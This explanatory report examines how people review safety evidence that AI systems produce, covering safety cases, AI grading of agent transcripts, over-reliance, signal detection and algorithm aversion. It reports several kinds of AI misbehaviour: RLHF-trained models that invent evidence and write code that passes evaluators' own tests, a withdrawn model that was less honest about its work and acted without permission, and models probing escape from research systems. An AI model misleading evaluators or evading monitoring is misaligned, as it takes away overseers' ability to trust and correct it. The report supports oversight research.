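# How people judge safety evidence produced by AI systems

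## What AI-generated safety evidence is and who reviews it

AI-generated safety evidence is material that an AI system produces and that people use to decide whether an AI system, often the next model from the same company, is safe enough to train, use or release. It includes test questions, grades on test transcripts, experiment reports and drafts of the safety case, which is the argument that connects the evidence. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept this material, and can err by believing flawed material or dismissing sound material. Few experiments have tested reviewers on real safety cases, so most of what researchers know about these mistakes comes from related tasks such as code review, medical diagnosis and fact-checking.

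### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries relied on such arguments long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". The writer of a safety case therefore has to name a use and a level of risk and show that the system stays below that level, but does not have to show that the system is harmless.

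Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own, work on the company's code. The claim is that the agent alters files outside its task in fewer than one task in 500. The evidence is a set of 2,000 test tasks in which the agent never did so. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim has two steps. The first is statistical. If the agent altered files outside its task in one task in 670, it would complete 2,000 tasks without doing so only 5% of the time, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate on tasks like these is lower than that. The second step is the assumption that real work resembles the test tasks and that the agent behaves the same way in both.

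A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the step between them. For example, the evidence would be wrong if whoever graded the 2,000 transcripts missed a violation. Even one violation in 2,000 would raise the 95% bound to about one in 420, and the claim would fail. The step from evidence to claim can also be doubtful when every grade is correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI research agent that saves a test for scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective) under the file name "scheming_test.py". The model under test could then learn what the test is for, so its good behaviour would tell the company little about what it does elsewhere. The claim itself may also be too narrow, since an agent could leak the company's code without altering any files.

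Developers do not always present their reasoning as a safety case. Bowkis and colleagues use a wider term, the overall safety assessment, for the final estimate of how likely a system is to be safe, based on all the evidence. It can be a safety case, a risk report, a compilation of results or one person's judgement.

### What an AI system can contribute

AI systems already write test items. Bowkis and colleagues report that agents now generate evaluation environments, the simulated settings in which a model under test receives tasks and tools, and cite Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the setting, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the result. A reviewer who is given only the final score does not see these choices.

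Graded transcripts are records of what a model wrote and did, with a verdict attached. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows the scale of AI grading. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 that month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this process. A risk report's statement that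 monitoring had found nothing serious would rest almost entirely on verdicts by AI systems.

A model can also grade a company's records. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, one of three sets of figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs, on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI:

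| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI involvement |
| AL3 | AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI works with no human in the loop |

Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and Anthropic reported no measured area at AL5. These figures matter for safety because they indicate how much of the development process people still direct. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own share of a project, that bias will skew every rating in the same direction, and a larger sample will not remove it.

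An experiment report covers what an agent tried, the results and the agent's conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues describe the early work of automated alignment researchers, in which agents already run experiments to improve a score that human researchers have chosen as a stand-in for good behaviour. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that agents can now do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. The report of such a task may take minutes to read, so the reviewer doesn't see most of what the agent did.

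A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, the cause of each, and the safeguard against it. For the coding agent, one entry might read "agent deletes a shared library; cause: ambiguous instruction; safeguard: daily backup". AI systems can help find these hazards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes teams of its strongest models that try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. A successful attempt both identifies a hazard and demonstrates it. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these models found no way out with the effort they made.

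The last kind is a draft of the safety case or risk report itself. Bowkis and colleagues place this mostly in the future. In their sketch of early automation, people still assemble the overall assessment from human and AI work, and judge whether the tests cover enough and whether the results carry over to real use. Later, the agents increasingly assemble it themselves, perhaps with concepts unfamiliar to people, and the human role becomes more like that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. A draft has more influence than any single test result because its writer selects which results the reviewer reads about, and in what order.

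### Why the reviewer's decision matters now

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the company wrote, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an idea borrowed from other industries. It called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

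OpenAI soon put the proposal into practice. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from each stage of development to the next. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that all developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

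In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is the habit of enumerating risks. This is a fair concern about any such document, because a list can look complete to the people who wrote it. Internal evidence can still stop a release. The same post relays the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI dropped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without permission.

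Reviewers are getting busier. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes a concern that if AI speeds up the development of successor models, researchers may have less time to evaluate each one. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the cognitive and social side of human supervision remains "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise.

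### Who the reviewers are and what they can see

The developer's own staff see the most evidence, and OpenAI's guidelines give several of them a formal role in reviewing it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business reporter 卜淑情, describes these roles in the most detail. Once the training team has finished its safety case, another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders: the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. Auditors are to receive enough access to verify the case's contents. The leaders who hold the veto, though, have the least time to read transcripts, so they will mostly judge the case and the dissent as written.

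Outside evaluators see only what the developer shows them, and can publish only part of it. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had figures on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its access also let it judge how strong the evidence was, and it treated informal Slack polls, in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, as very weak evidence. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring",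 according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Outside readers cannot repeat that comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too. Both reasons may be good, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see.

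Some outside evaluators are starting to work inside AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman had said OpenAI would follow. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations it chose, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to training checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. One of the claims it will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined. Mowshowitz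 sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and judges that they fall short of what Altman pledged.

Government research institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, study AI systems and the methods people use to assess them. Regulators apply legal duties and can read a developer's own account of how it meets them. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Such a document describes a process, so to find a wrong grade among thousands of transcripts, a regulator would need the transcripts or an auditor who has them. Lehane wrote in September that frontier laboratories in the United States still largely set their own rules. He backed two California bills, then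 on their way to the governor, that would designate qualified independent assessors and set standards for AI auditors.

### The two-day review

Bowkis and colleagues describe a cycle in which a developer uses many copies of one model, Agent N, alongside human researchers to assess the next model, Agent N+1. If the assessment is good enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work on tasks that include helping to assess Agent N+2.

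Suppose the coding agent from the miniature safety case is the successor in such a cycle. The current model writes the 2,000 test tasks, runs its successor through them, grades the transcripts and finds no violation. It then drafts a 60-page safety case, which concludes that the successor may work on the company's code. A reviewer at the developer receives the draft on Monday morning and has to accept or reject it by Tuesday evening.

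She has two working days, or sixteen hours. At five minutes per transcript, she can read 192 of the 2,000 if she spends no time on the draft. A single missed violation would disprove the claim, and if there is exactly one, a random sample of 192 has less than a one in ten chance of including it. She might do better to skip most transcripts and ask whether the tasks resemble the company's real work, whether anything in them revealed their purpose, or which hazards the draft leaves out. But each of those questions also takes hours, and the draft is the quickest thing to read and already offers an answer to all of them. The company loses time and good work if she rejects a sound case, but if she accepts a flawed one, the successor goes into service and begins writing the tests for the model after it.

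## What it means to rely on evidence too much or too little

The reviewer with the 60-page draft can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting AI-generated material that is wrong, such as a grade that misses a violation. Discounting means giving sound material less weight than it deserves, for instance because an AI produced it. Appropriate reliance means accepting sound material and rejecting flawed material because she can tell which is which. That ability matters because someone who accepts everything makes no mistakes while everything is sound, but would also accept the first flawed result.

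### Trust, agreement and acceptance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is something a person does. A reviewer may distrust an AI system and still accept its conclusion about safety because she has no other evidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the right advice.

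Agreement is not the same as reliance either. If the reviewer had already decided that the coding agent was safe before she opened the draft, her acceptance reveals nothing about the draft's influence on her. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgement and the advice already match. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. When the first judgement and the advice differ, there are four possible outcomes:

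| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |

Some researchers use "over-reliance" only for cases where wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, as in the table. The broader definition also covers a reviewer who was wrong from the start and accepts an AI system's matching error. In a safety review, the flawed claim is accepted in both cases, but in the second the AI may not have caused the reviewer's mistake.

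When people repeat an AI system's mistake, they haven't necessarily relied on it too much, because they might have made the same mistake without it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. An AI system gave them verdicts, 80% of which were right. When participants saw a wrong verdict without an explanation, the tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. In rounds without AI, the tutors got 52% of such items wrong and the online participants 54%. Most of these errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the advice added roughly 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the online participants.

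The rate at which a company's staff accept AI-written evidence does not show how well they review it, even if the rate is high. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 of 100 AI-written claims. If 98 of the claims are sound, she has wrongly rejected at least eight. If only 60 are sound, she has accepted at least 30 flawed ones. If exactly 90 are sound, she may have made no mistakes, or she may have accepted all ten flawed claims and rejected ten sound ones.

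### How far a reviewer moves

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how much the advice changed it. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the reviewer first estimates a 20% risk that the coding agent will cause a serious incident within a year. The AI estimate is 4%, and she revises hers to 8%. Her weight of advice is (8 − 20) / (4 − 20), or 0.75, on a scale where 0 means she ignored the AI estimate and 1 means she adopted it outright. If her first estimate had also been 4%, the formula would divide by zero, so it can't measure her reliance on the AI estimate when the two already agree.

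Her weight of advice, 0.75, doesn't measure whether she was right to lower her estimate from 20% to 8%. If the true risk is 3%, the change cut her error from 17 percentage points to 5, and she should have moved further. If the true risk is 18%, her first estimate was nearly right and her new one is less than half the true risk. The weight of advice would also be the same whether she had spent a day reading transcripts or simply deferred to the draft.

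The weight that advice deserves depends on how accurate it is compared with one's own estimate. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain that someone who gets a second estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people move only 30–35% of the way toward the other estimate. The appropriate weight rises above 0.5 if the adviser is much better than the person judging and falls below it if the adviser is much worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore separates measures of how far people rely on AI from measures of whether they should. The second kind requires researchers to look at good and bad advice separately. Interpreting a weight of advice, including the one in the pathology experiment on time pressure, requires knowing how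 accurate the advice was.

### Two reviewers with nearly equal skill

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, treats a reviewer's ability to tell good claims from bad ones as separate from her readiness to accept claims. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

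A reviewer's judgement of a claim can be modelled as an impression of how convincing it is. Sound claims are more convincing on average, but some flawed claims seem more convincing than some sound ones. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie in her judgement. The acceptance threshold is how convincing a claim must be before she accepts it. If she lowers the threshold, she rejects fewer sound claims but also accepts more flawed ones. She can reduce both errors at once only by becoming more sensitive.

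In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 20 are flawed. Reviewer A accepts 95% of the sound claims and 60% of the flawed ones, while reviewer B accepts 70% of the sound claims and 20% of the flawed ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims accepted | 76 | 56 |
| Sound claims rejected | 4 | 24 |
| Flawed claims accepted | 12 | 4 |
| Flawed claims rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.37 |
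| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.95 | 0.16 |

Sensitivity, or how well a reviewer tells sound claims from flawed ones, is usually measured by d′, which is z(share of sound claims accepted) − z(share of flawed claims accepted). The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. If reviewer A accepts 95% of sound claims and 60% of flawed ones, and reviewer B accepts 70% and 20%, then d′ is 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39 for A and 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37 for B, so their sensitivity is almost equal. A reviewer's threshold, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, and a higher c means a stricter reviewer. It is −0.95 for A and 0.16 for B, so B demands much more before accepting a claim.

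Whether a company should prefer A or B depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If rejecting a sound claim and accepting a flawed one each do one unit of harm, A's errors total 16 units and B's total 28. If accepting a flawed claim does ten times as much harm, A's total is 4 + 120 = 124 and B's is 24 + 40 = 64. The totals are equal when accepting a flawed claim does 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both errors equally. A is right 84 times and B 72, and a person who accepted all 100 claims unread would be right 80 times, more than B.

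The theory also gives the best threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the threshold as a likelihood ratio, here how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were sound than if it were flawed. A reviewer minimises the harm from errors by accepting a claim when this ratio exceeds the odds that a claim is flawed, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a flawed claim than to reject a sound one. With 20 flawed claims for every 80 sound ones, and accepting a flawed claim ten times worse, the threshold is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Someone with A's and B's sensitivity would then do best to accept about half of the sound claims and 9% of the flawed ones, so even B is somewhat too lenient.

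The share of flawed claims matters as much as the weight given to them. If only 5 of the 100 claims were flawed, A would do slightly better even with the tenfold weight, with a lower total of about 35 units against 39. The reviewer therefore needs some idea of how often the AI is wrong before she can decide how strict to be, but in a safety review that is part of what she is trying to find out.

An interface can shift the threshold without changing accuracy much. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 online participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some used AI tools to explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people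 who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the threshold. Each person did only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in sensitivity. Its "experts" were people who were good at word puzzles. If the shift also occurs in safety review, a company that monitored only its reviewers' accuracy could overlook it.

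Low sensitivity can result from the information a reviewer receives, not only from how she judges it. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* distinguishes between whether signs of a problem are accessible in time and whether the person overseeing the system can notice them. Training can help a reviewer who overlooks a suspicious line in a transcript, but a reviewer who receives only the final score can't see that line.

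### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Over-reliance can also occur without it, as when a reviewer studies a transcript carefully, misses the violation, and accepts the AI's incorrect grade. A reviewer who approves 200 correct grades without checking them may have strong automation bias but has not yet made an error.

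A system's good record can make over-reliance worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own finding that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people had become worse at spotting even obvious errors. He warns policymakers who require a human reviewer against confusing "human presence with human judgment". The reviewer in the two-day review has no time to read most of the transcripts, so she has to rely on grades she has not checked. Automation bias would show in how she treats the grades she could check.

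To detect this, researchers have to measure the work as well as the verdict. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how many steps a person would have needed without AI and calculate the share that the AI saved. If a job would have taken 20 steps and the person took 11, the score is 0.45. They tested the measure on 40 freelance developers who used AI tools to build web applications in either one hour or four. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit, while the share of AI-written code that developers kept and the mental effort they reported did not differ significantly. The steps without AI come from simulating an average user, although human raters judged over 85% of a sample plausible.

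Offloading is not always a mistake. Developers with high scores generally understood their finished code less well, but some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task and understood the result well. A safety reviewer could likewise ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar test and then question the test more effectively.

### Do people avoid algorithmic advice or prefer it?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people rely too little on algorithms. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before choosing whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, some participants practised with feedback on their own forecasts, some saw the model's results, some saw both and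 some saw neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the participants.

Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model outperform the human, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. In one of the two airline studies, though, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly did not lose confidence in the human after seeing human mistakes. Most participants who were equally confident in both still chose the human, so here too their reliance did not match their trust.

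Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference, for advice from algorithms over advice from people. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds (the actual weight was 164), and let them revise their guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told that the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from other people. Participants also favored the algorithm's advice when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected participants to rely less on the algorithm.

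Whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes explains part of the conflict. Logg's participants had not. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's mistakes either favoured the model or were roughly indifferent, so the two sets of results are compatible. Having one's own opinion also matters. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% over their own.

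Professional experience can increase resistance to advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants. Chen's tutors also often overrode correct advice. Having some control seems to reduce resistance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. A reviewer who can edit an AI draft might therefore accept it more readily, even if her edits fix nothing important.

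The kind of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation? (2025)* proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* explains that they prefer the human if either condition fails. The analysis combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to the National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*. A safety case needs little personal treatment, so on this account a reviewer's reaction should depend mainly on how capable she thinks the AI is. But *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across varied settings, and that information about the algorithm persuaded many of them to favour it but did not sway many others.

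People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates. The single person's advice should have received a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. Participants gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but also underweighted it more.

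### From the laboratory to a safety review

How far such a result applies to safety review depends partly on whether the participants were experts, whether the truth was known, and whether the participants faced long documents with real consequences.

| Study | Participants | Known truth | Task and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | University lab and online participants | Yes, real outcomes | Single forecasts; bonuses of up to $10 |
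| Logg and colleagues | Mostly lay people; 70 security professionals in one experiment | Yes, for the weight and forecasting tasks | Single estimates; mostly small prizes |
| Chen and colleagues | 47 tutors, 48 online participants | Labels agreed by experts | About 6 to 13 seconds per item |
| Benk and Miller | Online participants | Yes | About 30 to 50 seconds per puzzle |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 40 experienced developers | No single right answer | One or four hours of programming |

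The most common gap is that participants lack expertise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. Experts may be better at spotting flaws, but the security professionals show that experts can also be worse at using good advice, so results from lay people could be wrong about experts in either direction.

Researchers need to know the truth to count errors, which limits what they can study. A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but a claim that an agent will behave well in untested situations may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. If the truth is unknown, an experiment can measure how much AI advice changed people's judgments, but not whether they relied on it too much.

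The length of a task and the consequences of error can bias estimates of over-reliance in opposite directions. Someone judging a sentence of praise can check it in seconds and has less need to rely on AI than a reviewer with 2,000 transcripts, so short tasks may understate over-reliance. But the same person loses almost nothing by being wrong and has less reason to check at all, so low stakes may overstate it.

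## Why errors in AI-generated safety evidence are hard to see

A reviewer can reject a flawed claim only if she notices the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues argue that she will often miss it, even when the AI systems that produced the evidence are not trying to sabotage anything. Their worry is that an overall safety assessment could look compelling, survive extensive human checks and still be badly wrong. Their argument rests on five premises:

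1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced system is safe, so researchers have to infer it from proxies.
2. People are unreliable judges of that inference, in ways that more care does not fix.
3. Training AI systems to win human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss.
4. AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human ones.
5. Some future safety arguments may be too hard for any person to evaluate.

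They add that people can combine results wrongly even when every result is right, because results that share an assumption can fail together. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Researchers have tested only training for approval in a direct experiment with human evaluators, and a later reanalysis found serious faults in that experiment.

### Inferring safety from proxies

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. Developers use proxies to study safety because they cannot give a system the chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does. They test its honesty, study other models that researchers have trained to misbehave, or measure its internal activity, and then judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. Capabilities research has less of this problem, because a developer who wants a higher score on a coding test can look at the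 score.

This premise needs little experimental support, but it applies mainly to rare, serious failures in more capable systems. A company could let the coding agent work on real files, keep backups, and count how often it alters something outside its task, which would come close to measuring the failure directly. The company could not do the same for an agent that might one day disable the backups. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

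### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could specify what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Their examples of such tasks include deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about scheming in another.

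Bowkis and colleagues' evidence that such tasks exist is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A whole field can evidently be wrong for decades. Later experiments corrected the mistake, which is how science usually recovers from bad judgement. But they argue that safety research may not get that chance, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

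*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of such disagreement, but it doesn't remove a flaw that reviewers share, which the definition of a hard-to-supervise task requires.

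An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to showing a shared flaw. Participants compared unfamiliar texts, and Wu secretly swapped some of their stated preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people don't notice that a preference isn't theirs, their approval may reveal less about the text than a developer assumes. The second premise is therefore plausible by analogy, but nobody has tested it on people judging safety evidence.

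### What training for approval does to errors

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the reward model. If the raters overlooked a certain kind of error, this training does nothing to discourage it.

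Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 wrong sums, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 unstated assumptions, of which they catch 10%. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 10 wrong sums and 90 unstated assumptions remain. Reviewers will now catch only 18% of the remaining errors, down from 50%. Fewer errors get past them in total, 82 instead of 100, so the lower catch rate does not in itself leave them worse off. They are worse off if finding so few errors makes them check less carefully, or if training also teaches the agent to make wrong answers more convincing.

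Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for that second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training. For the passages, 35 evaluators experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to choose between two answers, and were shown the model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct decisions.

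The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks the students tended to write.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
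|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the general reward, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points, according to figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness did improve, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often.

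Comments from the evaluators suggest how the trained models misled them. The question-answering model invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively, and it no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them.

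In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found two major problems in the question-answering experiment. The reward models never saw the story each question was about, so they could reward only how plausible an answer sounded. In roughly 86–88% of cases, the model being trained saw too little of the story to work out the answer. When the researchers reran the general-reward setting with the original flaws, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

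Missing text is not the whole explanation, because when Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell. They fixed only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. For the programs, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

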